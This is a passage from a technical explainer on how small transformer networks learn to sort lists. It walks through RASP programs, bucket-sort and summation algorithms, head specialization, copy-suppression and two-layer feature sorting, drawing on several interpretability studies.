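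Counting takes a trick, because a head computes averages and not totals. The program relies on a start token in front of the list. Each item attends equally to the start token and to all smaller items, and the head collects a 1 from the start token and a 0 from everything else. With $c$ smaller items, the average is $1/(c+1)$. The MLP can then take the reciprocal and subtract 1 to recover $c$. For the list 7, 2, 9, 4, the first layer works as follows:

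| Position | Number | Attends equally to | Average | Smaller numbers | Place in the sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | start, 2, 4 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | start, 7, 2, 4 | 1/4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | start, 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

In the second layer, position 1 attends to the item with rank 1, which is the 2, position 2 attends to the 4, and so on. The program needs two layers because the second selection compares ranks, which the first layer has to compute by counting. In RASP, the program sorts lists of any length with any number of different symbols. Weiss and colleagues note that a real transformer would also need sufficiently stable embeddings for tokens and positions.

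### What the trained networks did instead

Weiss and colleagues trained four networks of the size the program calls for, two layers with one head each, to sort lists of up to 100 symbols from an alphabet of 100. The networks got 99.8% of output tokens right on average. When the researchers trained networks with one layer removed, average accuracy fell only to 99.0% on sorting, but from 99.9% to 23.1% on reversing a list, for which their RASP program also needs two layers. (Without labels, a network has to work out how long a list is before reversing it.) One-layer networks with two heads and twice the embedding dimension reached 99.9% on sorting, slightly better than the two-layer networks.

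These figures measure accuracy per token, so the gap is wider for whole lists. If errors are independent, a network with 99.9% accuracy would sort about 95% of 50-symbol lists correctly, while one with 99.0% would sort far fewer. The larger one-layer networks are therefore better evidence that one layer is enough for sorting.

A single layer can't follow the two-step program. Attention in the one-layer networks was instead relatively uniform, with each position attending to the whole list at similar strength. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned a form of bucket sort, which counts how often each symbol occurs and then writes out that many copies of each in order. Suppose the list is 5, 2, 0, 2. A head that attends equally to all four items passes on an average of their values, in which 0 and 5 each have a share of 1/4 and 2 has a share of 1/2. Adding these shares in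 symbol order gives running totals of 1/4 at 0, 3/4 at 2 and 1 at 5. The correct output at position $p$ in a list of $n$ items is the smallest symbol whose running total is at least $p/n$, which gives 0, 2, 2 and 5 for the four positions.

Every position receives the same counts, so the MLP can do the rest of the work at each position separately. This requires a wide embedding, because the vector at each position needs room for a separate count of every symbol. With 100 symbols and embeddings of 256 numbers, these networks had enough room. The two-step program needs an extra layer but doesn't have to store all these counts. Gatmiry and colleagues similarly write that one layer can sort in principle if its embedding is large enough.

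The bucket-sort explanation is plausible, but it is based on the attention patterns and on the fact that equal attention would be enough. Training with a second layer did not produce the two-step program either. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns of their two-layer sorting networks with the program and found no match.

They then tested whether a network could use the program's attention patterns at all. They trained a two-layer network with an extra loss, the mean squared difference between each of its attention distributions and the program's. This difference was small, so they multiplied it by 100 before adding it to the usual loss on the answers. After 250 passes through the training data, the network got 99.0% of tokens right on lists from a 52-symbol alphabet, and its attention patterns clearly resembled the program's.

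Training can therefore reach these patterns, but it did so only when the loss rewarded them. The experiment used only one network per task, and the extra loss constrained only where the heads attended. The MLPs were free to compute something other than ranks, so the matching attention patterns do not show that the network ran the whole program. Researchers have since tried translating trained networks back into RASP.

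### Searching for the next number

Qi and Zhong analyzed even smaller sorting networks during a four-day bootcamp in January 2023. Each network had about 15,000 parameters and a single attention layer with one head, without an MLP or layer normalization. The scores for the next token are therefore little more than a weighted sum of what each attended token contributes through the OV circuit, so the QK and OV tables describe nearly everything the network does.

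They trained one network on each of three tasks. The percentages are shares of whole lists that the network sorted without a mistake.

| Output | Lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a time | 10 distinct numbers from 0 to 14 | 100%, tested on every possible set of numbers |
| One number at a time | 10 numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of harder lists |
| All at once | 1 to 10 numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 100% in initial tests, two failures in a million further lists |

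Qi and Zhong first trained on uniformly random lists, but the one-at-a-time network then did poorly on inputs such as five 0s and five 1s, often confusing the two digits near the middle of the output. They therefore added the harder lists to the training data. These lists use only some of the digits, so they contain more repeats.

When the numbers are distinct, the network sorts them by finding each number's successor, the next larger number in the list. Qi and Zhong found this method directly in the weights. The QK table has high entries only where the key is larger than the query, and among those keys, the entries tend to be higher for smaller ones. The OV table's largest entries lie on its diagonal, so the network predicts the number that the head attends to most. The positions of the input numbers barely affected the attention scores, as expected for a rule that depends only on value.

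The QK table does not follow the rule for large gaps. When 10 of 15 numbers are in the list, the successor can be at most 6 higher than the current number, and only 9 of the 3,003 possible sets contain a gap of 6. For these gaps, the network paid more attention to copies of the current number than to the successor. The input with the highest loss was a shuffled version of 0, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14. The network still sorted all nine sets, and Qi and Zhong think this is probably because it had seen all of them in training. The 100% accuracy therefore does not show that the general rule works everywhere.

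The search fails when the list contains repeated numbers. To sort 4, 7, 4, the network must output 4, 4, 7. It must output 4 after the first 4 and 7 after the second, but the current number is the same both times. If the head attends only to larger numbers, the network outputs 7 after the first 4. If the head also attends to equal numbers and favors the smallest, the network keeps outputting 4.

Position information can determine whether the network should repeat the current number $t$ or move on to its successor. If the number of items larger than $t$ is at least the number of places left to fill, the network should move on. Otherwise it should repeat $t$. In the example, two places remain after the first 4 and only one item is larger, so the network should repeat the 4. After the second 4, one place remains and one item is larger, so the next number is 7. This rule requires counting, so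 a network can't apply it by finding a single item.

### Adding up the whole list

The network that produced its output all at once had learned a different algorithm. It computes the item at any place in the sorted list without first finding the item before it. Let the input be $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, and let $x$ be a candidate for the output. Define

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x)$$

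An item contributes nothing to the score of any candidate up to its own value. Above that, it subtracts 1 for every step by which the candidate exceeds it. To find the item at place $k$, counting from 0, the network adds a line whose slope depends on $k$:

$$f_k(x) = f(x) + (k + 0.5)\,x$$

The candidate with the highest $f_k(x)$ is the answer. For the list 3, 10, the scores of some candidates are:

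| Candidate $x$ | $f(x)$ | $f_0(x) = f(x) + 0.5x$ | $f_1(x) = f(x) + 1.5x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | **1.5** | 4.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | −7 | −2 | **8** |
| 12 | −11 | −5 | 7 |

With $k = 0$ the highest score is at 3, and with $k = 1$ it is at 10. To see why this works in general, let $N(x)$ be the number of items that are at most $x$. Raising the candidate from $x$ to $x + 1$ makes each of those items subtract one more, so the score changes by

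$$f_k(x+1) - f_k(x) = k + 0.5 - N(x)$$

The score rises while at most $k$ items are at or below the candidate and falls once there are $k + 1$. Its peak is therefore at the smallest number with at least $k + 1$ items at or below it, which is the item at place $k$. The extra 0.5 prevents ties. Repeated items also work, since two equal items add 2 to $N(x)$ at the same point. For the list 4, 4, 7, the peaks for $k = 0, 1, 2$ are at 4, 4 and 7.

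Qi and Zhong matched each part of the formula to a part of the network. In the OV circuit, each number's contribution is a roughly piecewise linear function of the output that peaks at the number itself. This is the shape of $\min(0, a_i - x)$, up to scaling, a constant and a multiple of $x$. The start token's contribution favors larger outputs and supplies the linear term. In the QK circuit, the numbers 0 to 8 all receive nearly equal attention, so the head adds up their contributions with equal weight. The attention on the start token, relative to those numbers, grows almost linearly with the output position, as the factor $k + 0.5$ requires. The softmax doesn't change which output scores highest, because dividing all the weights by the same total scales every candidate's score by the same factor.

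The network departs from this scheme in two ways. The number 9 gets less attention than the others, perhaps because it contributes nothing to $f$ when no candidate is larger than 9. For the first output, the head attends more to small numbers, so it seems to find the minimum by selection and use the sum only for later outputs.

The formula also suggests why the rare failures occurred where they did. At the boundary between two numbers, the correct answer's score can exceed its neighbor's by as little as 0.5, while the sum contains up to ten contributions that are only roughly linear. In one of the two known failures, the input had two 8s and eight 9s, and the network output one 8 followed only by 9s. The error was in the second place, where the ideal score of 8 is just 0.5 above that of 9. In the other failure, with one 0 and seven 9s, the network output 5 in the second place. There the ideal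 score rises by only 0.5 per step from 0 to 9, so a modest error can give a number in between the highest score. Qi and Zhong think that training on more lists with exactly two different numbers would probably fix such cases.

### Why the easier task had the worse result

The network that sorted repeated numbers one at a time had a higher average loss than the all-at-once network (0.015 against 0.0003), even though it had the advantages of always sorting ten items and seeing its own earlier outputs. It produced an 8 in place of the first 9 when given five 1s and five 9s, and it produced seven 8s when given six 8s and four 9s.

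Qi and Zhong suspect that this network mixed the two algorithms. For current numbers from 0 to 4, it spread its attention fairly evenly over keys in the same range, as the sum requires. For current numbers from 5 to 9, it still tended to attend to larger numbers, as in the successor search. The tendency to attend to larger numbers appeared early in training, and the network later seemed to move partway toward equal attention. On this account, the successor search is easier to start learning but hard to get right when numbers repeat. The all-at-once network never has the previous output to search from, so it could only learn the sum.

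They tested this by making the attention query the same whatever number the network had just produced, so the head could no longer select numbers larger than that one. With this restriction, the loss fell to about 0.0003, accuracy rose to 100%, and the OV circuit again showed piecewise linear contributions. This improvement is good evidence that the previous output had been leading training toward the worse solution.

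Qi and Zhong also improved accuracy by clipping the loss on individual predictions at 0.02. Accuracy rose from 98.6% to 99.5% on random lists, but only from 96.8% to 97.1% on harder lists. They were not sure whether the trick would work in general.

### Could the same sum explain uniform attention?

Qi and Zhong's all-at-once network and the one-layer networks of Weiss and colleagues had the same kind of task. They took a start token and a list with repeats, used no causal mask, and produced the sorted list in place. They also attended almost equally to the whole list. It is reasonable to infer that Weiss and colleagues' networks, which were larger, used something like the sum, although nobody appears to have inspected their OV circuits for it.

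The two explanations use the same rule. Bucket sort chooses the smallest symbol whose running total reaches the required place, and the peak of $f_k$ is the smallest number for which the running total $N(x)$ exceeds $k$. They differ in where the network does the calculation. In bucket sort as Weiss and colleagues describe it, the head delivers the counts, and later computation at each position turns them into an answer. In Qi and Zhong's network, which has no MLP, the shape of each number's contribution performs this calculation, and the readout only has to pick the highest score. A network with an MLP could do the calculation in either place or split it between them, and its attention pattern would look the same in every case.

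Like the sum, the RASP program counts the items below a given value, but it makes the comparison in the QK circuit, by attending only to smaller items. The sum makes the comparison in the OV circuit, because the contribution of $a_i$ begins to fall only when the candidate exceeds $a_i$. Attention patterns therefore show comparisons between numbers in the RASP program but not in the sum.

### Order in the attention weights

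A head's attention weights can also represent the order of a list. In *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train 475 networks with embedding dimensions from 2 to 128. Each network had one attention layer with one head, followed by linear layers. It took a shuffled list of the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 as input and chose two neighboring items to swap, then repeated this on the new list. It received a reward of 1 for the swap that put the list in order and a penalty of 0.001 for each of the other swaps.

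With embedding dimensions above 16, 99.2% of the networks for six numbers output a correct swap for every possible arrangement, but only 37.4% of the networks for eight numbers did. Bhalla and colleagues looked at the attention weights at the last position, which can attend to the whole list. Larger numbers tended to get larger weights, so the weights roughly matched the list's order. The network usually swapped the neighbors with the largest drop in weight from one to the next. With weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, for instance, the largest drop is between the second and third items, which are in the wrong order.

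The fit was far from complete. In the networks for six numbers, the weights put about 87% of pairs in the right order once the embedding dimension reached about 30, compared with 78% in the accurate networks for eight numbers and 50% by chance. The chosen swap had the largest difference about 76% of the time and one of the two largest more than 92% of the time. Accuracy stopped improving at much smaller embedding dimensions than the fit to this rule did, so small networks could choose good swaps without following the rule closely. The evidence is also correlational, because the measurements compare the weights with the choices but don't test whether changing the weights changes the choices.

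### Two heads that share the work

In *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, McDougall (2023) published a one-layer network with two heads and no MLP as a puzzle, expecting solvers to reverse-engineer it completely. The network sorted sequences such as 11, 2, 5, 0, 3, 9 one number at a time. His own analysis found that it searched for successors, as a single head can, but that each head handled different parts of the number range.

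Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, studied how this division arises. Their standard network has two heads and sorts ten distinct numbers between 0 and 50. They tracked its QK and OV tables, its loss and two measures of complexity through training.

The main measure is the local learning coefficient, which describes how many nearby settings of the weights do almost as well as the current one. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

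$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient, and $c$ and $m$ are constants. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, they form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, and $\lambda = 1$. A weight that does not affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low coefficient therefore means that the solution sits in a broad basin and leaves much of the network's freedom unused, and in this sense it is simple. The definition applies only at a minimum, which a network in training never quite reaches, so researchers trust comparisons between stages more than the values themselves.

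The second measure, circuit rank, adds up the ranks of the QK and OV matrices. It can be misleading. In a network without layer normalization, circuit rank fell sharply while accuracy was still only 20%. The local learning coefficient fell only much later, when the heads divided the numbers between them.

The standard network developed in three stages:

1. **Initial learning.** In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the local learning coefficient rose. The diagonals of the OV circuits began to form.
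2. **Overlapping heads.** Loss and complexity stayed fairly constant. Both heads copied numbers, and their ranges partly overlapped.
3. **Vocabulary-splitting.** The heads divided the number range into contiguous blocks, and each block belonged to one head. The loss fell further, and so did the local learning coefficient.

The network thus became simpler after it had already learned to sort. Vocabulary-splitting also appeared, in a noisier form, without weight decay. Weight decay was an obvious possible cause because it pushes weights toward zero during training. Urdshals and Urdshals take this result as support for the idea that neural networks tend toward simpler solutions even without explicit pressure. However, complexity also dropped slightly in a one-head network, which cannot split the vocabulary between heads, and this weakens the link between the drop and vocabulary-splitting.

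With three or four heads, two still split the numbers between them, while the rest covered the whole range.

### Copy-suppression

When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the same design on lists whose numbers were closer together, it went through the first three stages and then kept changing. The first head's blocks shrank and the local learning coefficient kept falling. Eventually the second head copied every number in the range, and the diagonal of the first head's OV circuit turned negative, so the first head lowered the score of any number it attended to. Since both heads attended to similar numbers, the first partly cancelled the second's copying. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression, after a similar behavior other researchers had found in GPT-2.

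To see what the suppressing head contributed, they replaced its output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the predictions became less confident. The head therefore made correct predictions somewhat more confident. Since it works by lowering scores, it must on balance have lowered those of competing numbers more than that of the correct one.

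In GPT-2, copy-suppression tends to make the model less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that it serves to calibrate both GPT-2 and the sorting model, since lower confidence reduces the loss of a model that is often wrong, while higher confidence reduces the loss of one with perfect accuracy. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because GPT-2's suppressing heads come in later layers than its copying heads and can react to their output, whereas the sorting model's two heads work in parallel.

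### How gaps in the training data decide the outcome

The closeness of the numbers turned out to matter a great deal. Urdshals and Urdshals trained two-head networks on some three dozen datasets and recorded the mean and variance of the gaps between neighbors in the sorted lists. In the standard data the mean gap is 4.7. They changed it by removing lists with large gaps, by allowing only certain gap sizes, or by changing the length of the lists or the range of numbers. Besides vocabulary-splitting and copy-suppression, they found a third outcome, one-head sorting, in which the weights of one head became so small that it was effectively switched off. These are some of their results:

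| Training data | Mean gap | Variance of gaps | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many large-gap lists removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| Fewer removed | 2.2 | 2.2 | Copy-suppression |
| Fewer still removed | 2.7 | 3.9 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Only gaps of 2 to 8 | 4.8 | 3.9 | One-head sorting |
| Only gaps of 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | Copy-suppression |
| Only gaps of 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | Vocabulary-splitting |
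| Standard lists | 4.7 | 14.7 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Lists of 23 numbers | 2.2 | 2.3 | One-head sorting |

When the mean gap between numbers is similar, the outcome moves from one-head sorting through copy-suppression to vocabulary-splitting as the variance of the gaps increases. The proposed explanation is that uniform gaps make the task easy enough for one head. Weight decay then shrinks the other head until its weights are too small to dominate a block of numbers. That head may still make small corrections over the whole range, which is copy-suppression. If the data are simpler still, even these corrections help too little to offset weight decay, and the head disappears. The weaker head's share of the total weight size separated the three outcomes cleanly, which fits this explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals did not test whether changing the strength of weight decay moves the thresholds.

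Mean and variance alone do not determine the outcome. The second and last rows of the table have almost the same values but different results, so the shape of the distribution or the length of the list must matter too. For some datasets, the outcome also varied with the random seed, and the table shows the most common one. Training history matters as well. A network that had split the numbers switched to copy-suppression when the researchers trained it further on lists with small gaps, but a network with copy-suppression did not switch back when they trained it on the standard lists.

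The mean gap also affects how finely the heads divide the range. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list continues with 12 and 15, all within one head's block. The OV circuit copies 12 and 15 equally well, so the answer depends on how much more attention 12 gets. If the attention score falls steadily as the key gets larger, the scores for 12 and 15 differ by 3 times the slope. Numbers that are closer together need a steeper slope to produce the same difference. A head can maintain a steep slope more easily over a short block than over a long one, so small gaps should lead to many short blocks.

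The measurements are consistent with this argument. Across networks with mean gaps from about 2 to 18, the slope multiplied by the mean gap was nearly constant. A line fitted to this product rises only from about 0.48 to 0.54, while the slope falls to about an eighth of its starting value. The blocks were also longer in networks with larger mean gaps. Urdshals and Urdshals did not alter the slopes directly to test whether this changes which gaps a network sorts best, so the causal part of the argument remains a hypothesis.

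The standard network was weakest on gaps that were rare in training. The average loss was between 0.30 and 0.62 in the parts of the QK circuit that handle only large gaps, each of which accounted for less than 0.5% of the training cases, and below 0.04 in the parts next to the diagonal. The worst input for Qi and Zhong's network for distinct numbers also contained the largest and rarest gap. In the data of Gatmiry and colleagues, however, small gaps are the rare ones, and their single-stage solutions, which sort without the second attention layer, fail on lists of consecutive numbers.

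## Sorting by several features with two layers

The one-layer networks described so far sorted plain numbers, which have a single order. In 2022, Li and McClelland trained networks to sort items by shape, then by color within each shape, then by texture within each color. Networks with two layers and one head per layer learned to do this almost perfectly, but one-layer networks of about the same size did not. Li and McClelland suggest that the two attention layers divide the task.

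### Data and network size

Li and McClelland generated 100,000 lists of 5 to 50 items, choosing at random from the 125 possible items. They trained on the roughly 46,000 lists of up to 25 items and tested length generalization on the other 54,000 or so. Each training run had 32,000 updates on batches of 128 lists, or about 89 passes through the training lists. They trained each design with four random seeds.

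The network receives each item as a bundle of features, not as one of 125 unrelated tokens. The item's embedding is a sum of learned vectors for its shape, color, texture and label:

$$x = e_{\text{shape}} + e_{\text{color}} + e_{\text{texture}} + e_{\text{label}}$$

An end-of-sequence token, or end token for short, follows the input list, and the network outputs another one when it has finished sorting.

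The one-layer networks have wider embeddings so that their number of weights is comparable to that of the two-layer networks. If each attention layer has the usual four square matrices, the one-layer networks have about 159,000 attention and MLP weights and the two-layer networks have about 164,000. A second head in the same layer normally adds no weights, because the heads split the embedding's width.

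### Accuracy on longer lists

The table gives average token-level accuracy on lists of 26 to 50 items, with standard deviations across the four seeds.

| Task | Design | Order encoding | Item accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by shape | [1] | labels | 76.49 ± 2.99 | 51.75 ± 5.35 |
| Sort by shape | [2] | labels | 91.01 ± 2.76 | 78.02 ± 5.89 |
| Sort by shape | [1,1] | labels | 99.60 ± 0.07 | 98.41 ± 0.23 |
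| Sort by shape | [1,1] | sinusoidal positions | 57.04 ± 10.75 | 16.50 ± 6.52 |
| Sort by shape | [1,1] | learned positions | 73.15 ± 11.65 | 40.51 ± 14.28 |
| Group by shape | [1,1] | labels | 98.41 ± 0.32 | 99.31 ± 0.16 |

These appear to be results under teacher forcing, since Li and McClelland report rollout separately.

When the two-layer networks with labels picked the wrong item, it was usually very similar to the right one. If a network gets features wrong only when it also gets the label wrong, a wrong label came with an average of about 0.75 wrong features out of three in the [1,1] networks, compared with 1.5 in the [1] networks and 1.2 in the [2] networks. Some of the two-layer networks' errors may involve items with identical features, which only the label can tell apart. If the lists can contain repeats, about a quarter of the items in a 38-item list have the same features as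 at least one other item.

If errors were independent, a label accuracy of 98.41% would mean that only about 54% of 38-item lists had no label errors. Li and McClelland found that sequence-level accuracy fell as lists got longer, but the two-layer networks scored very well when sequences with up to 5% of their tokens wrong counted as correct.

### Labels compared with positions

Replacing random labels with ordinary position encodings hurt the two-layer networks more than removing a layer did. Part of the gap in label accuracy arises because the test lists are longer than the training lists. With position encodings, the network has to output each item's position instead of a random label, and no training list goes past position 25. About a third of the items in the longer lists come after that position, so a network that outputs only positions it saw in training can reach a label accuracy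 of at most about 66%.

This limit does not apply to item accuracy, which also fell sharply. Sorting by features barely depends on the input order, but an unfamiliar position encoding can still disturb comparisons between features because the network adds the encoding to the same vector that holds the features. Learned encodings have a further problem because training never adjusts the vectors for positions above 25, so they keep their random starting values.

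The networks with position encodings also did worse on lists of the lengths they trained on, so unfamiliar positions can't be the whole explanation. Li and McClelland suggest that networks with learned encodings get less practice with later positions because fewer training lists include them. They suspect that an item's position is difficult to read out from sinusoidal encodings.

The range of labels limits how long a list can be. In Li and McClelland's workshop version, the labels run from 0 to 49, so a list can have at most 50 items. Li and McClelland note that a larger range would allow longer lists. A concurrent paper, anonymous at the time, presented the same method and, according to Li and McClelland, showed that it was effective on a range of algorithmic tasks.

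Li and McClelland's 2023 journal version adds that the label embeddings depend on the task and capture the order of the sequence when the task requires it. This may be an advantage over fixed sinusoidal encodings, which have the same form for every task.

### Why one head in one layer has difficulty

One-layer networks did learn some regularities. For example, an item with the first value of every feature always comes first in the output, and an item with the last value of every feature always comes last. But the networks failed to sort the items in the middle, possibly because of the form of the embedding.

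Because the embedding is a sum, the attention score of an item in the first layer is also a sum. For a given current item, the score of another item is

$$s = a(\text{shape}) + b(\text{color}) + c(\text{texture}) + d(\text{label})$$

The four functions can change with the current item, but they cannot change with the rest of the list. Suppose that red comes before purple and purple before blue, that all items have the same texture, and that the network has just output a purple circle. Consider two lists:

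- In one list, a blue circle and a blue square remain, so the blue circle should come next. Both items get the same score for color, so circles need a higher shape score than squares.
- In the other list, the network has already output a red circle, and a red square remains, so the red square should come next. Both items again get the same score for color, so squares need a higher shape score than circles.

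No set of scores satisfies both conditions, and the labels can't resolve the conflict because they are random with respect to the features. So a single head in the first layer cannot always give the correct next item the most attention. The network might still sort if later computation could recover the answer from a mixture of items, as in the bucket-sort explanation of Weiss and colleagues' networks.

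The first output doesn't have this problem because the network has not yet output anything it needs to exclude. The head only needs to favor low values, giving shape the most weight, then color, then texture. This fits the finding that the one-layer networks failed in the middle positions.

The same reasoning may explain why two heads in one layer did better than one. In a random list of 15 items, the average training length, the next item in sorted order has the same shape and color as the current one about 25% of the time, the same shape but a new color about 47% of the time, and a new shape about 27% of the time. With two heads, one could attend to more items of the current shape while the other attends to the beginning of the next shape, and the MLP could select between them. A one-layer network with three heads could in principle devote one head to each case, but Li and McClelland did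 not report results for that design.

A second layer makes two solutions possible. One is for the first attention layer to add information about which items are left to the current position. The first list still has a blue circle and the second has no circles left, so the second head could favor circles in the first list and squares in the second.

Alternatively, because the first MLP is nonlinear, it could in principle give each combination of shape, color and texture its own code. The second head's scores would then no longer have to be a sum of separate parts, and the head could search for the successor among 125 combinations, much as a one-layer network searches among plain numbers. This solution would not need the first attention layer, but it is unclear whether the MLP's 64 hidden units are enough.

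### What the two heads attend to

The attention patterns favor the explanation that the first attention layer helps. In the trained [1,1] networks, the first head tended to spread its attention over the unsorted items with the same shape as the current item, while the second head attended almost only to the next item in the correct output. Li and McClelland found this pattern consistently across sequences and seeds.

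Suppose the input is a blue circle with label 3, a red square with label 11, a purple circle with label 12, a blue square with label 26 and a red circle with label 40, all with the same texture. If "unsorted" means items that the network has yet to output, an idealized version of the pattern is:

| Current token | First head attends mainly to | Second head attends to | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| end token | no current shape to match | red circle | red circle, 40 |
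| red circle | purple circle, blue circle | purple circle | purple circle, 12 |
| purple circle | blue circle | blue circle | blue circle, 3 |
| blue circle | no circles left, more attention to the end token | red square | red square, 11 |
| red square | blue square | blue square | blue square, 26 |
| blue square | no squares left, more attention to the end token | end token | end token |

The first head can produce this pattern even though its scores are sums, because it does not have to identify which item comes next. It only has to add a large bonus for the current shape and a smaller one for later colors.

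The second head makes that choice. After the red circle, it has to select the purple circle over the blue one. After the blue circle, it has to select the red square, which requires finding both the next shape and the earliest color within it. The first head gathers information about the current group, and the second selects an item by all the features that matter, so the heads do not each handle one level of the sorting rule, such as shape or color. The second head's OV circuit, the last MLP and the readout then together have to recover the selected item's features and label.

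Networks that learned to group by shape had similar attention patterns. In that task, items of the same shape keep their input order, so the second head has to select by label instead of by color and texture, as it does in the sorting network. The one-layer sorting networks attended somewhat to later items in the output, but without a consistent structure across shape groups. Li and McClelland think this may be because the same heads had to combine information about the group and read out the next item at the same time.

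### Attention to the end token

The first head's attention to the end token rose toward the end of each shape group, and it rose by similar amounts in early and late groups. Li and McClelland take this as another sign that the network processes one group at a time, because the end token is only relevant after the whole list is sorted.

The softmax could produce the rise without any change in the scores. Suppose each remaining item of the current shape has a score of 3, the end token has a score of 1, and everything else scores so low that its share is negligible. The exponentials of 3 and 1 are about 20.1 and 2.7. The end token then receives about 4% of the attention with three items of the shape left, 6% with two, 12% with one, and nearly all of it with none.

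Such a token, which receives attention when nothing else matches, is called an attention sink. The separator between input and output may also be one in Gatmiry and colleagues' number-sorting networks (2026). As the gap between the current number and its successor grew, the first attention layer attended less to the input numbers and more to the separator and the numbers already in the output. Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that the first layer probably contributes less to the answer when the gap is large.

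In Li and McClelland's networks, however, attention to the end token could still be useful to later parts of the network. In the first layer, the end token's vector is the same for every list, so attending to it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the attention weight. That weight depends on how many items of the current shape remain. A large weight could indicate that the group is finished and that the second head should look for a new shape. The networks also predicted the final end token almost perfectly, so they detected when nothing was left to sort. The attention patterns cannot show whether the networks used the end token's weight for this or whether the weight was only a by-product.

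### Feature order in the embeddings

The input has a separate unit for each color, so nothing in it indicates that purple comes between red and blue. The network has to learn this order from examples.

Li and McClelland compared the embeddings using dot products and found that shapes next to each other in the sort order had more similar embeddings than shapes far apart. The same was true of colors. The vectors for shape, color and texture were mostly orthogonal, so the network could compare items on one feature without much interference from the others. The texture embeddings were smaller and reflected the sort order less clearly. Li and McClelland suggest that this is because texture comes last in the sorting rule, and short lists seldom contain several consecutive textures within one combination of shape and color.

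To follow this development through training, they compared the embeddings with an artificial code in which each feature value is a bell-shaped bump centered on its place in the order. For continuous bumps with spread $\sigma$, the similarity between the values in places $k$ and $l$ is proportional to

$$e^{-(k-l)^2 / 4\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, neighboring values have a similarity of 0.78, values two places apart 0.37, and values four places apart 0.02. Li and McClelland fitted the spread separately for each feature and measured how much the resulting similarities differed from those of the real embeddings. A small difference means the embeddings form a smooth sequence in the right order.

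All three features began to become ordered at about the same time. Later, color matched the artificial code faster and more closely than the others, while the similarities between shapes moved away from a smooth order.

The task might explain this. In the 15-item example above, a change of color within the same shape is the most common step, so the network gets the most practice at ordering colors. The first head can attend to the rest of a group by detecting only whether two shapes are the same. Shape order matters when the network moves to a new group, which happens at most four times per list.

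A smooth code is convenient for sorting because the next color may be missing from the list. A query that matches purple best and blue somewhat less will select purple if it is in the list and blue otherwise. But sorting does not require such a code. Each feature has only five values, so a QK circuit could store an arbitrary score for every pair even if the embeddings were orthogonal. The similarities indicate that the networks learned something about the order, but they don't establish that the attention heads use it in this form.

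### Which information each layer prioritizes

The 2023 journal version goes beyond the input embeddings with a method for measuring how much a layer's representation space prioritizes different aspects of each item. Li and McClelland found that the representations prioritized information that guides attention over information the network only has to read out later.

The task determines which information guides attention. When a network sorts by shape, color and texture, these features determine where it should attend next. The network mainly has to preserve the label until the readout, except when it needs the label to tell identical items apart. When a network groups by shape, the label determines the order within each group, and the network only has to preserve color and texture until the readout.

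The accuracies in the 2022 experiment have the same pattern. The two-layer sorting networks were better at items (99.60%) than at labels (98.41%), and the grouping networks were better at labels (99.31%) than at items (98.41%). These differences are small, but partial credit favors items, so the grouping result is more convincing.

A representation that prioritizes shape makes it easier for a later head to attend by shape, but it does not establish where that head gets its information, because later weights can amplify a small part of a representation enough to make it decisive. The measure also does not by itself distinguish the first attention layer from the first MLP, since both contribute to the second layer's input. Consistent with these limits, the journal version states that the first layer "tends to" transform the input so that the second layer can share computation across repeated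 parts of a task, such as the successive shape groups.

### Evidence for task decomposition

Li and McClelland infer task decomposition in the single-task networks from attention patterns with two distinct stages that recur across seeds, and from the fact that two layers outperform one at about the same number of weights. The difference in accuracy is far larger than the variation between seeds, so it is strong evidence that the second layer helps, but much weaker evidence for how. Adding a layer also puts an MLP before the final attention layer, and that MLP might solve the problem without any information about the rest of the group.

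The attention patterns make it more likely that the first attention layer matters, since a head with no function would be unlikely to attend so consistently to the current shape. But a head can attend to relevant items and pass on information that later parts of the network don't use. Li and McClelland write that the first layer of the single-task networks "relied on" attention to items of the same shape, but they report no ablation of these networks.

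They did run ablations on networks trained on all six tasks. These networks could still largely sort and group when the first layer could attend only to a token naming the task. This suggests that not every two-layer network needs to attend to the current group in its first layer. It does not show how the single-task networks sort, since they had no such token. In the same test, the second layer could attend only to the correct next item, so it had no wrong items to choose from.

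Two interventions on the single-task networks would distinguish between the explanations. The first intervention is to remove the first head's attention to items of the current shape. If the second head depends on information about the remaining group, the network should then leave groups too early or return to items it has already output. If only the MLP matters, accuracy should hardly change, as long as the replacement for the head's output keeps any constant the later layers rely on. The second intervention is to force the first head to attend to the end token while items of the current shape remain. If the network uses that attention to detect that a group is finished, it should move to the next shape too soon, and most errors should be in the choice of shape.

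Gatmiry and colleagues ran comparable removals and redirections on networks that sort plain numbers. Researchers could run the same tests on sorting by features, since Li's publication list links to public code for the journal version.

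## Six tasks in one two-layer network

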